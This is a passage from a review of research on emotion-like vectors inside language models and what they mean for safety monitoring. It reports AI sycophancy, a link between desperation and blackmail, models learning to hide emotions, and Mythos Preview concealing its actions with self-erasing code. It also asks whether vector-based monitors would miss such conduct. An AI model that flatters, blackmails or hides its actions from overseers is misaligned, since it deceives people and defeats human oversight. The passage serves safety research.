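van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found the same division between pleasant and unpleasant in two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 at their highest. In the second model, it was strong in the early stages of processing and collapsed later. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, extended the search to twelve models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Results in this field depend heavily on method: Hollowell cites work by Jeong in which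 choices of procedure reduced the agreement between studies to almost nothing.

Hollowell did not test whether the vectors change Gemma's behavior. *The Geometry of Yes* tested behavior in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, and found that strengthening positive emotions made both models more sycophantic. Its experiments also gave evidence against the obvious explanation, that positive emotion has this effect by making a model seek approval. The sycophancy finding independently supports the result about affection and flattery, but not the one about desperation and blackmail.

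Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors while a model is in use, so that a spike in the desperation vector could trigger human review. The care robot's distress alarm was similar, but it responded to the patient's state rather than the machine's. Sofroniew and colleagues also warn against simply penalising a model for expressing negative emotions, because it might learn to hide them.

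Mythos Preview sometimes concealed what it had done, in one case with code that erased itself. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a different tool and found activity related to concealment and avoiding suspicion, but its report did not give readings for the emotion vectors. Peiris proposes taking those readings. If the vectors were inactive during these episodes, a monitor based on them would have missed the most dangerous conduct.
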